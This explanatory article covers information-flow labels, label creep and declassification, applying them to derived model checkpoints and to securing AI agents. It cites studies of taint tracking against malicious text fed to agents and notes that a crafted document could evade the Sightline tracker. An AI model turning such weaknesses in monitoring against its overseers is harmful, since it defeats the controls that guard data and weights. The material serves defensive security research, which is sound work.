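# Label creep, declassification and the sensitivity of derived model checkpoints

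## What are information-flow labels, and what is a derived checkpoint?

An information-flow label marks how restricted a piece of data is and carries over to anything a computer system computes from that data. Researchers developed the idea in the 1970s, mostly for military computers that held both secret and unclassified files. Developers of large AI models now face a similar problem, because engineers make many other files from a trained model and somebody has to decide how closely to guard each one. A derived checkpoint is a model file made from another model's weights or by training on another model's outputs.

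### Access and flow

Most computer security is access control, which checks whether a person or program may open a file but does not restrict what happens to the content afterwards. Information-flow control governs where the content may go once it has been read. This matters when a program reads something on a user's behalf. In *Protecting Privacy Using the Decentralized Label Model*, Myers and Liskov give the example of Bob, who prepares his tax return with WebTax, a program he does not trust. WebTax needs to read his figures, so Bob cannot protect them by denying it access. He wants the figures to go into the tax form and nowhere else. The firm behind WebTax also has information to protect, because the program uses a proprietary database and every finished form reveals a little of it to the customer. With access control alone, Bob would have to inspect the WebTax code himself to check that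 it does not leak his figures.

The military version is stricter because users may conspire. *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (Denning, 1976) requires a secure system to stop users from opening files above their clearance and from learning the contents by "collaborating in arbitrarily ingenious ways" with people who can open them.

### Labels, the lattice and the join

In Denning's model, every object, whether a file or a single program variable, has a security class, which later writers usually call its label. The flow relation A → B means that information labelled A may go into an object labelled B. The join A ⊕ B is the label for anything computed from an A and a B together. If a program computes a value from inputs labelled A₁ to Aₙ and stores it in an object labelled B, then A₁ ⊕ … ⊕ Aₙ → B must hold. Some systems fix the destination's label and refuse the write if that label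 doesn't permit the flow, while others let the label float, raising it so that the write is allowed.

In Denning's definition, information flows from *a* to *b* whenever *a* affects the value of *b*, even if nothing is copied. For example, if *b* starts at 1 and a program runs the instruction "if a = 0 then set b to 0", anyone who looks at *b* afterwards learns whether *a* was zero. This is true even when *a* is 5 and the program never writes to *b*. Denning called this an implicit flow.

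The smallest useful system has two labels, Low and High. Information may move from Low to High or stay where it is, and it may not move from High to Low. In his tutorial Sandhu (1993), in *Lattice-Based Access Control Models*, writes out the join: Low with Low gives Low, and every other combination gives High. A summary of ninety-nine public files and one secret file is therefore High, whatever the summary happens to contain. (Repeat that often enough and most of the system ends up High, a drift known as label creep.)

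Labels can also use compartments. Denning describes a system with medical, financial and criminal records, where an object's label is the set of record types it may hold. Medical information may flow into any object whose label includes "medical", and the join of two labels is their union, so {medical} ⊕ {financial} = {medical, financial}. Neither {medical} nor {financial} outranks the other. Governments commonly combine levels with compartments and join each part separately. In Sandhu's example, combining a Top Secret document in compartment A with a Secret document in compartment B produces a document labelled Top Secret, {A, B}. Neither input had that label, and a reader cleared for only one of them cannot open the result. The number of possible labels also grows quickly. Four levels and eight compartments allow 1,024, though a lattice that Sandhu reproduces from common military practice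 uses 21.

In a lattice of labels, any two labels have a join, which is the least restrictive label that is at least as restrictive as both. Denning derived this structure by requiring flow rules to be consistent. If information may flow from A to B and from B to C, it is pointless to forbid the flow from A to C, since a program could do it in two steps. Allowing the instruction "c := a + b" while forbidding "c := a" would be just as inconsistent, because a programmer could set *b* to zero and run the permitted instruction. The join must therefore be at least as restrictive as the label of each input. It must also be no more restrictive than necessary, so if *a* and *b* may each flow into C separately, their combination may too.

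### Reading, writing and noninterference

Labels need rules about who may do what with the labelled data. The best known come from *Secure Computer Systems* (1973), by D. Elliott Bell and Leonard LaPadula of the MITRE Corporation, a research contractor to the US Air Force. The paper assigns each running program a clearance and a set of need-to-know categories, and each file a classification and its own set of categories. It treats any access without adequate clearance or need-to-know as a compromise, so a program may not read a file classified above its clearance.

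That rule alone does not prevent leaks, because a program with a Secret clearance can read a Secret file and copy it into an unclassified one that anybody can read. The \*-property (pronounced "star property") prevents this by forbidding "writing down" to a lower level. Bell (1974), in *Secure Computer Systems*, the third volume of the same series, reduced the check to a comparison with one current level for each program. The program may read files at or below that level, append to files at or above it, and have full write access only to files exactly at it. Bell also exempted "trustworthy subjects" from the \*-property, provided someone had demonstrated that they would not cause the leaks it is meant to prevent. Systems built this way need some such exemption to allow declassification, the deliberate lowering of a label.

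The Bell–LaPadula rules concern reading and writing. They do not directly describe the result anyone wants, which is that people without clearance learn nothing. Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, defined that result and named it noninterference: one group of users does not interfere with another if nothing the first group does has any effect on what the second group sees. Suppose *w* is a sequence of commands, each tagged with the user who gave it. Write view(u, w) for what user *u* sees once the machine has run the sequence, and purge(w, G) for the same sequence with every command from group G struck out. Group G does not interfere with group H when

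view(u, w) = view(u, purge(w, G)) for every sequence w and every user u in H.

If G's members have secret clearance and H's do not, H's members see exactly what they would have seen if G's members had never logged in. In one of Goguen and Meseguer's examples, a file does not exist at the start. If the commands that create and change it do not interfere with *u*, the system will always report to *u* that the file does not exist, whatever other people have since put in it.

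An equivalent test for programs is easier to picture. In the version in *Expressive Declassification Policies and Modular Static Enforcement*, by Banerjee, Naumann and Rosenberg, one runs a program twice, from starting points that agree on everything public but may differ in their secrets. If the program is noninterfering, the two runs also end in agreement on everything public. The result depends on what counts as visible. Banerjee and colleagues note that an observer might watch anything from a program's outputs to its running time or battery use. Like Denning, they leave covert channels such as running time and battery use out of their analysis.

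Harmless pieces of information can sometimes add up to a secret, which matters when files are combined. Goguen and Meseguer called this the aggregation problem, and their definition does not deal with it either. The join does not solve it, because the label it produces is never higher than the inputs require. Besides being too strict about a combination, as with the ninety-nine public files, a lattice can therefore be too lax.

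### Weights, checkpoints and what engineers make from them

A large language model consists mainly of numbers called weights, which training adjusts until the model predicts its training text well. A checkpoint is a saved file of those weights, or a set of files that can run to terabytes for the largest models. Unlike a secret war plan, a checkpoint reveals little to someone who reads it, and most of the worry is about what a computer can do by running it.

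Engineers usually modify a checkpoint after training. Quantization, for example, stores each weight in fewer bits, which makes the model smaller and cheaper to run. A model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and 35 gigabytes at 4 bits.

Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on additional data, usually far less than the original training used. It might teach a general model to answer legal questions or to follow a company's house style. This produces a new checkpoint, typically with the same number of weights as the old one.

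An adapter stores a fine-tune's changes in a small, separate set of weights and leaves the base model's weights unchanged. In a common design, two thin tables with about 65,000 numbers in total represent the change to a table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights (about 16.8 million numbers). To use the adapter, one loads it with the base model.

Merging arithmetically combines the weights of several models into one model. The simplest method averages the weights at each position. The models generally need the same internal layout, so they are usually fine-tuned from the same base model.

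Distillation trains a student model to imitate a teacher model's outputs, which may be the text the teacher writes or the probabilities it gives to each possible next word. The student doesn't need to receive any of the teacher's weights, and it can be much smaller or have a different design. Information still flows from teacher to student under Denning's definition, because the teacher affects what the student learns.

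People often chain these operations. For example, a developer may fine-tune a model twice, merge the results and quantize the merged model. The lineage of the final checkpoint is the record of all the models and datasets that went into it.

### Why developers guard weights at all

The policy research organisation RAND (2024) set out the case for protecting model weights from theft. It cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, but estimated that running a finished model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). A thief with the weights would need only some computing power and the model's architecture, which the structure of the weights might reveal. The thief could then use the model without the developer's restrictions or monitoring. RAND was concerned about national security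 as well as commercial loss, because models might become capable enough to help with serious attacks.

RAND listed 38 ways to gain access to model weights, from exploiting unpatched software to bribery and armed break-ins. Two of them bear directly on derived checkpoints. One is distillation, and the other is additional, less secure copies of sensitive data, which a thief can take however well the developer guards the main copy.

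The study also proposed five security levels, each describing the attackers a system should be able to withstand. These levels have since become common vocabulary in the field.

| Level | Attacks that the system can probably thwart |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Attempts by amateurs, and untargeted mass attacks |
| SL2 | Most opportunistic efforts by professional hackers |
| SL3 | Operations by cybercrime syndicates, and by insiders such as disgruntled employees |
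| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states |

In 2024 RAND considered SL5 out of reach. The levels grade the defences around a model but don't specify which models need which defences. RAND expected that to depend on an assessment of each model's risk, and suggested that developers might protect potentially risky models by default until someone had assessed them.

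*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is now the draft standard for the top level. It describes an adversary equivalent to a thousand people with skills years ahead of the public state of the art, working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion. Its main concern is protecting a model that can automate AI research. The draft applies to "covered models", which are frontier models that pass a capability threshold (a level of dangerous ability that calls for stronger protection). Each developer sets its own threshold. The draft also counts models' outputs among the assets to protect, because an adversary could use them for distillation.

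The draft also includes flow control, which it takes from the security catalogue of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The catalogue distinguishes where information can travel from who may access it. Thiergart and colleagues apply flow control to incoming data by holding outside material in a staging area until it passes a screening for content meant to corrupt a model. To guard against weights getting out, they want a physical limit on how fast data can leave the enclave that holds them.

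Suppose a developer has put a high label on a frontier model. Within a month, its engineers may have made a 4-bit copy, a dozen adapters, a merge of two fine-tunes and a small student for use on phones. The join gives each of these at least the parent's label. Noninterference doesn't allow a lower label either, because changing the parent's weights would almost always change the derived file. Yet the student may have few worrying capabilities, while the 4-bit copy may do nearly everything the original can. A rule for labelling the model must therefore cover every file derived from it and specify whether any of them may carry a lower label than the original.

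## Why do labels drift upward until everything is restricted?

A join is never less restrictive than any of its inputs, so if a system applies it at each step and changes labels in no other way, its labels can only stay the same or rise. In a finite lattice, they must eventually stop rising. *APPA* (2026), a design for controlling AI agents, notes that the label on an agent's whole run changes finitely many times and then settles. That final label may well be the most restrictive one. Buiras, Stefan and Russo (2015), in *On Dynamic Flow-Sensitive Floating-Label Systems*, use "label creep" to mean the point at which a program's label has risen so far that the program can no longer do anything useful.

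### The high-water mark

ADEPT-50, one of the first systems to label files automatically, let many people use one IBM computer at the same time. The System Development Corporation built it for government and military sites that held classified files. Weissman, in *Security controls in the ADEPT-50 time-sharing system* (1969), describes a controversy over how to label a new file made from old ones. Operations staff feared that an automatic method would over-classify too many files, and security officers feared that it would under-classify too many. The designers assumed that most new files come from existing files, and gave each new file the combined label of everything the user had opened so far.

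The system kept two running records for each job, which was roughly one user's session. When the job opened its *e*-th file, with level A_f and compartments C_f, the system computed

A(e) = max(A(e − 1), A_f)

C(e) = C(e − 1) ∪ C_f

where A(0) was the lowest level and C(0) was empty. Any file that the job created took the current A and C as its label, and the system updated that label when the job closed the file. Weissman called the pair the "high-water mark", after the ring that shows how full a bathtub has been.

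Suppose an analyst opens an unclassified phone list and then a Secret report in the compartment CRYPTO. She types up a lunch rota from the phone list. The rota is labelled Secret, {CRYPTO}, although nothing from the report went into it. If she had written and closed the rota before opening the report, it would have been unclassified. Weissman acknowledged that the scheme "rarely underclassifies, and tends to overclassify" files that a user creates late in a job.

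ADEPT-50 had four levels and up to sixteen compartments, so the mark could rise at most 19 times before it reached the top of the lattice. In practice it stopped at the job's clearance, since the job could not open anything above that. Users could lower their job's clearance with a command, but never below the current mark. A new job started with a clean mark, but the files from the old job kept their labels.

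Newer systems apply the same rule inside a single program. In LIO, a Haskell programming library that Buiras and colleagues work on, each computation has a current label. When a computation with label *l* reads data labelled *d*, its label becomes *l* ⊔ *d* (⊔ is another common symbol for the join). After that, it may write only to places whose label is at least as restrictive. Once it has read a secret, it can't write anything to a public channel, even a constant such as 42.

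LIO offers a partial remedy called toLabeled. The program runs the part that needs the secret as a separate computation, whose label rises separately. The program then gets back a sealed result with a High label, and the program's current label returns to its previous level. The program can store the result or pass it on without raising its label, but opening the result raises it.

### Branches on secret data

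Labels also spread through decisions. To catch the implicit flows that Denning described, a system keeps a label for the program's current position in its code, known as the program-counter label or pc. When the program branches on a High value, pc becomes High, and every step inside the branch inherits it. *SPA* (2026), a scheme that checks an AI agent's plan against its labels, uses this formula for a step that refers to variables x₁ to xₙ:

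label of the step = pc ⊔ label(x₁) ⊔ … ⊔ label(xₙ)

A step can therefore be High even if all the data it uses is Low.

It might seem enough to raise labels only in the branch that the program takes. Buiras and colleagues show why this leaks, with a short program in which *h* is High and the other two variables start Low:

1. Set *l* to true and *tmp* to false.
2. If *h* is true, set *tmp* to true.
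3. If *tmp* is false, set *l* to false.

If *h* is true, step 2 changes *tmp* inside a branch on a secret, so *tmp* becomes High. Step 3 then does nothing, and *l* remains true and Low. If *h* is false, the program skips the change in step 2, so *tmp* remains false and Low. Step 3 then branches on a Low value and sets *l* to false, and *l* stays Low. In both cases *l* equals the secret, and anyone may read it.

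One way to fix the leak is to raise the label of every variable that the program could have changed, whether or not it did. LIO can do this automatically by raising the labels of Low variables just before the program's own label goes up. This removes the leak but causes some label creep. Buiras and colleagues concede that all of these variables may end up with labels that are too high.

### One label for a whole file

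Labels rise faster when each one covers more data. ADEPT-50 labelled whole files, so one Secret paragraph made a long report Secret. LIO by default puts one label on everything in a computation's scope. Other systems label each variable separately, which is more precise and takes more work.

Language models make precise labelling difficult because any word in the prompt may affect any word of the output. According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), the only safe assumption at present is that the output carries the labels of all the inputs. The paper calls the result "label explosion", in which every piece of data ends up labelled "everything" and tracking labels becomes pointless.

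A checkpoint is even harder to divide. Because training repeatedly adjusts the weights together, an engineer generally can't identify the weights that came from one document and restrict only those, so the whole file gets one label.

### Ten artefacts, eight of them High

A hypothetical developer starts with a frontier checkpoint (F) labelled High, and a public text collection (P) and a small open model (O), both labelled Low. Its engineers then do seven jobs.

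| Job | Output | Why the output is High |
|---|---|---|
| Quantize F | 4-bit copy | F is the only input |
| Fine-tune F on P | Fine-tune | High joined with Low |
| Have F write a dataset | Dataset | F produced the text |
| Train a copy of O on the dataset | Student | Low joined with High |
| Merge the fine-tune with F | Merge | High joined with High |
| Have F grade O's answers | Grades | High joined with Low |
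| Read the grades, then retune O on P | Retuned O | The engineers' decision depended on High data |

All seven outputs are High, so eight of the ten artefacts now are. The exceptions are P and O, which nobody has changed.

The retuned O is High even though its starting weights and training text were Low and it contains none of F's weights or output. It is High because the engineers looked at the grades before deciding how to retune it, which amounts to a branch on High data. If the grades were pass or fail, at most one bit of information passed from F to the retuned model. A 4-bit copy of a model with 70 billion weights holds 280 billion bits. Both files get the same label because a lattice with only Low and High can't represent how much information has flowed.

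Each High output also makes later outputs more likely to be High. At the start, two of the three possible pairs of artefacts include a High one, and by the end 44 of the 45 do. Engineers don't pick their inputs at random, though, and every job in the example involves F or something derived from it. Somebody who fine-tuned O on P without looking at the grades would get a Low model, but under ADEPT-50's rule the model would be High if they had opened F earlier in the same job.

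### What system design can do

A developer can slow the drift by arranging the work so that less of it involves High data. In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) measured how much this helps in networks of AI agents that pass work to one another. Their simulator moves labels around but runs no language model.

A typical task in the simulator consists of 20 tool calls, which are requests to run some other program, such as a file search or a bank transfer. Some calls need the results of others. The simulator divides the calls among the agents, marks some of them as sensitive and runs the task in many different orders. An agent becomes High when it makes a sensitive call or receives High material from another agent, and it stays High from then on. Nothing in the simulation can lower a label. The measure of harm is

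utility loss = number of High tool calls / total number of tool calls

A call is High if it brings in sensitive data or if the agent making it is already High. Gregory and colleagues use the share of calls that are High as a stand-in for lost usefulness, reasoning that a security system may block or quarantine them.

One simulation study compared ten ways of connecting five agents, with ten million runs for each. The ideal layout gives agents exactly the direct links that the task requires. A mesh, in which every agent can talk to every other, did equally well. When four of the 20 calls were sensitive, utility loss exceeded that of the ideal layout by about 3 percentage points in a ring, 4 in a hierarchy and 5 in a star, where messages go through a central coordinator. The coordinator is labelled High as soon as one sensitive message passes through it, and so is every agent that later receives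 material from it. In a separate test with one sensitive call per task, the gap from the ideal widened as tasks grew from 4 calls to 20.

Denser networks, those with a larger share of possible links between agents, tended to lose less utility. The rank correlation between density and utility loss was −0.96, where −1 would mean that a denser network always lost less. Loss tended to be greater when the average distance between agents was longer, with a correlation of 0.87. These associations are strong, but they come from only nine layouts.

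Using more agents also reduced the loss, because labels accumulate separately in each agent's memory. Assigning the sensitive tools to a few agents instead of scattering them reduced it too. A dense network has more links to monitor, though. A mesh of five agents has 10, and a mesh of 20 has 190.

Gregory and colleagues conclude that design alone cannot prevent the loss, because it occurs even in the ideal layout. This is partly because their simulation counts a sensitive call towards the loss even if its label never spreads. With ten sensitive calls out of 20, the loss is therefore at least 50 per cent in any layout. The gap between good and bad layouts is more informative, and it was a few percentage points in the five-agent test with four sensitive calls. Gregory and colleagues have not yet checked whether real agents behave the same way.

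### Passing on fewer labels

Another approach is to drop the labels of inputs that made no difference to the output. Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues (2024), in *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models*, tried this with models that answer questions from retrieved documents. Their program produces an answer from all the documents, then removes the more restricted ones and measures how probable the model's answer remains without them. If it is nearly as probable, the program discards it, generates a new answer from only the remaining documents and gives it their lower label.

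One test of the method on Llama 2, a family of models from 2023, used questions about pairs of news articles, one reliable and one unreliable. The labels here marked untrustworthy material, and the join works the same way, with "untrusted" as the more restrictive label. A lower label was possible for 647 questions, and the smaller model found it for 57 per cent of them. In 23 per cent of the cases where the program lowered a label, it dropped one that it should have kept. These mistakes made the answers worse but let no restricted material through, because the program wrote each new answer without the restricted documents.

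Generating an answer again takes little compute. The equivalent for a checkpoint would be to repeat the training without the High input, for example by retuning O without reading the grades. That may be feasible for a small model, but it doesn't help with the 4-bit copy, because without F there is nothing to quantize.

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, tried instead to keep restricted material out of the agent's view. They started with a basic agent whose conversation has a single label, the join of the labels on all its messages, and every action inherits that label. They then ran this agent on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, travel, banking and Slack tasks, with and without rules that block actions whose labels are too high. These runs included no attacks on the agent.

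| Tasks | Basic agent, no rules | Basic agent, rules enforced | FIDES, rules enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

The basic agent completed far fewer tasks once the rules applied, except in travel, where the rules permitted most of the tools it needed. Labels for untrusted data again caused most of the drop. A single untrusted email made the whole conversation untrusted.

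When a tool result's label is too high, FIDES, the system that Costa and colleagues built, stores the result in a variable and gives the model only the variable's name. The model can still tell a tool to use the variable without seeing its contents, and the label on the conversation doesn't change. If the model needs to know something about the contents, it can ask a second model that has no access to tools. FIDES can restrict the reply to a yes or no and record this restriction in the label, so that a rule can allow a one-bit reply but refuse free text. Costa and colleagues did not test this last feature. A label that recorded capacity in this way could distinguish the retuned O from the 4-bit copy.

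FIDES does not prevent implicit flows, so someone who can see which tools an agent calls, and in what order, may still learn something about the secret data behind those choices. Costa and colleagues accepted this because full noninterference would in effect stop an agent from doing anything publicly visible after reading a secret. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) are less comfortable with ignoring such flows. They argue that doing so makes the guarantee weakest where data and control are interchangeable, and where leaks through control can be efficient.

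In a test by Cai, Tang and colleagues (2026), described in *Ghost in the Agent*, FIDES reported a flow in 94 of 140 scenarios in which no information had passed, and missed 23 of 40 implicit flows. Cai and colleagues' own tracker, NeuroTaint, made one false report and missed three implicit flows in the same scenarios. They also wrote the benchmark, so the comparison may favor their tool.

### Sightline and the price of a miss

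Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sightline*, collected places where open-source programs call a language model, from 2,103 groups of related code repositories. They reconstructed plausible inputs, ran four models on them and had three other language models judge which inputs had visibly affected each output. Between 12 and 14 per cent of inputs had no visible effect. For a single call, then, the cautious rule of passing every input's labels on to the output is right about most inputs. The unnecessary labels build up when one program's output becomes the next one's input.

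Sightline is a tool for finding these unnecessary labels. It measures attention, the mechanism through which a model draws on earlier words as it produces each new one. Xu and colleagues proved that, in a standard model of this kind, a small change to an input can affect the output only through the attention that later words pay to that input. But attention is a poor guide by itself, because a model may attend heavily to an input without using it, or attend very little to an input that decides the answer. Xu and colleagues therefore trained Sightline on examples to recognise which patterns of attention mean that the model used an input. They used other examples to set the cut-off so that, on average, Sightline misses no more than a chosen share of the true flows.

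Another test of Sightline used an agent running on Qwen3-8B, a small open model, while attackers fed it malicious text. The test compared methods on 120 of the agent's turns, with the permitted miss rate set at 5 per cent. Sightline removed 50.0 per cent of the label creep, defined as the labels from inputs that did not affect the agent's action. Its miss rate, averaged over task runs, was 3.9 per cent. The best of seven other methods removed 38.3 per cent of the creep. Sightline also kept enough labels for a simple rule against acting on untrusted data to block all 34 of the attackers' actions. These are good results, though they come from one small agent.

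A miss does more harm here than in the method of Siddiqui and colleagues, because Sightline leaves the original output in place. That output still contains the High information but now has a Low label, so everything computed from it starts with the wrong label too. In the ten-artefact example, a Low label on the dataset that F wrote would make the student Low as well, and the developer might publish it. The developer can later remove the continuing nuisance of an unnecessary High label, but can't recover a model's weights once other people have downloaded them.

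Even at a low miss rate, misses add up over a long project. At 3.9 per cent, a project with ten true flows would lose at least one label about a third of the time if the misses were independent. They probably aren't, since Xu and colleagues note that flows through the same piece of code tend to be missed together. Their bound is also an average, and it relies on new cases resembling the ones they used to set the cut-off. An attacker who designed a document to evade Sightline would break that assumption.

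A more basic difficulty with checkpoints is that Sightline only removes labels for flows that didn't happen, and the ten-artefact example has almost none. F affected the 4-bit copy, the fine-tune, the dataset, the student, the merge and the grades. It also affected the retuned O, unless the engineers would have done the same whatever the grades were. Even a perfect tracker would leave at least seven of the ten artefacts High. To lower any of those labels, somebody would have to declassify the artefact by deciding that the information it contains from F is harmless.

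## Who may lower a label, and what makes that safe?

Most useful programs break noninterference, because they let a secret affect something that a low-level observer can see. Suppose a login program's stored password is "heron" in one run and "otter" in another, and somebody types "heron" both times. The program lets them in the first time and turns them away the second, so what they see depends on the secret. Even from the refusal, they learn that the password isn't "heron". A login program could satisfy noninterference only by ignoring the stored password.

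In *Declassification*, Sabelfeld and Sands give two more examples of disclosures that noninterference forbids. An employer may want to publish the average of a set of secret salaries, and a seller may want to reveal information once the customer has paid for it.

Designers therefore add exceptions, and each exception makes some person or program a trusted downgrader. The ordinary label checks can't catch a downgrader's mistakes, because a downgrader is allowed to do what those checks forbid. If the salary program has a bug and publishes one person's pay, the system will treat that figure like any other output the program has cleared. Bell's "trustworthy subjects" were trusted downgraders. Myers and Liskov object that such a downgrader acts with the authority of someone every user must trust, and that no such person exists when users distrust one another.

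Under noninterference, secure parts remain secure when combined. Downgrading also removes this convenient guarantee, as Cecchetti, Myers and Arden (2017) note in *Nonmalleable Information Flow Control*. Much of the research on declassification is an attempt to recover some weaker guarantee.

### Four dimensions of release

Sabelfeld and Sands sorted the many proposals for controlling declassification along four dimensions: what a system releases, who controls the release, where in the system it happens and when.

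Rules about *what* limit the content. For example, a program might be allowed to reveal whether a secret whole number is odd or even, and nothing else. An observer who learns that the number is even still can't tell 4 from 6. If s(n) is what the public sees when the secret is n, the rule is

s(m) = s(n) whenever m and n are both odd or both even.

Noninterference is the strictest rule of this form, with s(m) = s(n) for every m and n.

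Rules about *who* may require the owner's permission, or may require that no attacker can influence the release.

Rules about *where* information may be declassified can refer to labels or to program code. A common label rule lets information flow from High to a special declassifier level and from there to Low, but never directly from High to Low. This gives up Denning's principle that if information may flow from A to B and from B to C, it may also flow directly from A to C, so that information from High can reach Low only through the declassifier. A code rule names the statements in a program that may release information.

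Rules about *when* information may be released can tie a release to an event, such as confirmation of a payment. They can also concern effort, for instance by requiring that no attacker can work out a whole secret in a feasible amount of time. Sabelfeld and Sands also place rules that tolerate sufficiently improbable leaks in this group, on the slightly strained ground that such leaks are rare.

They considered adding *why* and agreed that the reason for a release matters, but left it out because designers settle that reason before anyone writes the code.

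### Laundering a card number

A rule on one dimension can fail completely if no rule covers the others. Sabelfeld and Sands describe a shop whose system may reveal at most four digits of a customer's credit card number when the customer buys something, so that the shop can keep a log. The rule limits what the system releases but doesn't specify who picks the digits.

Suppose the number has 16 digits and an attacker can choose the positions:

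| Purchase | Positions requested | Digits the attacker now has |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 5 to 8 | 8 |
| 3 | 9 to 12 | 12 |
| 4 | 13 to 16 | 16 |

Every purchase obeys the rule, but after four the attacker has the whole number. Researchers call this laundering, which means using a legitimate release mechanism to extract more than its designers intended. The shop could prevent it by always revealing the last four digits, so that the requester has no choice of digits and further purchases reveal nothing new. It could also apply the limit to the card instead of the purchase, by recording which digits it has already revealed and refusing to reveal others.

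In *Localized Delimited Release*, Askarov and Sabelfeld (2007) concluded that preventing laundering requires defences on several dimensions together. Most formal definitions, however, start from one dimension.

### Delimited release

The best-known definition for *what* is delimited release, from Sabelfeld and Myers's *A Model for Delimited Information Release*. The programmer marks each expression that the program may release, such as "the average of these salaries", and gives it a lower label. Sabelfeld and Myers call these expressions escape hatches. The program may reveal their values but nothing more about the secrets used to compute them.

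Let c be a program with escape hatches e₁ to eₙ, released at labels ℓ₁ to ℓₙ. Let M₁ and M₂ be two possible states of the computer's memory before the program runs. Write M₁ =_ℓ M₂ if they agree on everything that an observer at label ℓ may see. The program satisfies delimited release if, for every ℓ, M₁ and M₂,

if M₁ =_ℓ M₂, and eᵢ has the same value in M₁ and M₂ for every i with ℓᵢ ⊑ ℓ,

then c(M₁) ≈_ℓ c(M₂).

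Here ℓᵢ ⊑ ℓ means the observer may see information labelled ℓᵢ. The last line means the observer sees the same results if both runs finish. Without escape hatches, the definition reduces to noninterference.

Suppose Ana earns 30,000 and Ben earns 50,000, and a program may release their average. A program that computes it correctly publishes 40,000. It would publish the same figure if the two salaries were swapped, so an observer can't tell who earns more. A program that abuses this permission first copies Ana's salary over Ben's and then publishes the "average", which is now 30,000. Both programs contain the same release statement, so a reviewer who looked only at that statement would pass both.

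The definition rules out the dishonest program because it evaluates the escape hatches in the starting state, before the program can tamper with anything. The true average is 40,000 before and after the swap, so the two runs should publish the same figure, but the dishonest program publishes 30,000 in one and 50,000 in the other.

Another of Sabelfeld and Myers's examples is an electronic wallet that reveals only whether it holds enough money for a purchase. An attacker can write a loop that tests a price, subtracts it from the balance if the answer is yes, and then halves the price for the next test. If the balance is a whole number from 0 to 255, eight answers reveal it exactly. Delimited release rules out this program too.

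Sabelfeld and Myers also built a checker that enforces the definition. Its main restriction is that a program may not change a variable before using it in an escape hatch, which is sometimes stricter than necessary. For example, a program might replace a secret number with 0 if it is even or 1 if it is odd, then release the result. This reveals less than the escape hatch permits, but the checker still rejects the program.

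The definition can't express a policy such as "release either of these secrets but not both", because it allows the program to reveal every escape hatch. It also doesn't stop the card attack if each purchase is a separate run, since no run reveals more than the four digits requested.

Sabelfeld and Sands point out another gap in delimited release. Suppose a program may release a scrambled version of a password, and no two passwords have the same scrambled version. Delimited release then lets the program publish the password itself, because under its definition an observer who sees the scrambled version can already tell any two passwords apart. The definition doesn't account for how hard the unscrambling would be.

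Rajani, Coleman and Kanabar's system in *A graded modal approach to relaxed semantic declassification* controls *what* is released by attaching a function to each protected secret. The secret can be released only by applying that function. The result can itself be protected by a further function, which allows a release in stages.

### Owners and their policies

The decentralized label model of Myers and Liskov is mainly about who may lower a label. It removes the need for a downgrader that everyone must trust. A label is a set of policies, each naming an owner and the readers that owner allows. If a file has the label {Ana: Cleo, Dev; Ben: Dev, Eli}, only Dev may read it, because only Dev is on both owners' lists. The join of two labels keeps all the policies from both.

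An owner can relax its own policy by adding readers or removing the policy altogether, but can't change anybody else's. Formally, a program may change a label from L₁ to L₂ if

L₁ ⊑ L₂ ⊔ L_A

where L_A contains a policy with no readers for each owner on whose behalf the program may act. Those owners' policies can disappear from L₂ because L_A already covers them. Every other policy in L₁ must still be enforced by L₂.

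In the WebTax example, the half-finished tax form has the label {Bob: Bob; Preparer: Preparer}, where Preparer is the firm behind the program. Each owner allows only itself to read the form, and a reader needs permission from both, so nobody can read it. WebTax acts on the firm's behalf and removes the firm's policy from the finished form, which Bob can then read. It has no authority to remove Bob's policy, so it can't send his figures to anyone else. Myers and Liskov recommend giving the firm's authority only to the small routine that hands over the form, so that a bug elsewhere in WebTax can't release the firm's database.

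The same scheme would suit a model with several contributors. If a developer fine-tuned F on a hospital's records, the new checkpoint's label would contain one policy from the developer and one from the hospital. The developer couldn't publish the checkpoint without the hospital's agreement.

Ownership settles who may authorise a release. It doesn't prevent an outsider from manipulating a program that already has the owner's authority.

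### Keeping attackers away from the decision

A program might have a public switch x and a secret z, and publish z if x is on. An attacker who can change x controls whether z is published, and one who can get another secret copied into z can have that secret published instead. Neither attacker needs permission to declassify anything, because the program does the declassifying.

Myers, Sabelfeld and Zdancewic, in *Enforcing Robust Declassification and Qualified Robustness*, call a program's declassification robust if attackers can affect neither whether it releases information nor what it releases. An active attacker, who interferes with the program, then learns no more than a passive one who only watches. To define this, they treat the program as trusted code c with gaps that the attacker can fill. Write c[a] for the program with attack a in the gaps. Leaving aside programs that never finish,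 the requirement is that for all memories M₁ and M₂ and all attacks a and a′,

if c[a] looks the same to the attacker from M₁ and from M₂, then so does c[a′].

If one attack can't distinguish two possible secrets, no other attack can either. A reviewer therefore only has to consider what the system releases when nobody interferes with it.

To enforce robustness, the system also tracks integrity, meaning how trustworthy each piece of data is. A program may declassify only trusted data, and untrusted data must not affect whether the declassification happens. The card rule fails this requirement because the attacker supplies the positions.

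An ordinary login screen also violates robustness, because an untrusted user's guess affects the answer. Myers and colleagues therefore let programmers endorse untrusted data, which means declaring that the program may treat it as trusted. They call the resulting weaker guarantee qualified robustness.

Endorsement can be abused, as Cecchetti and colleagues show with a sealed-bid auction. Alice and Bob each send an auctioneer a bid, labelled so that nobody can read it unless both agree. Bob can't read Alice's bid, but he can submit "Alice's bid plus one". The label rules permit this because his bid is just as secret as hers. The auctioneer then endorses both bids and opens them, and if Alice bid 100, Bob wins with 101.

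A login program can go wrong in the same way. If it labels the user's guess as secret, faulty code elsewhere can supply the stored password as the guess. The label check allows this because the password and the guess are equally secret. The login program then endorses the guess, compares the password with itself and admits somebody who doesn't know it.

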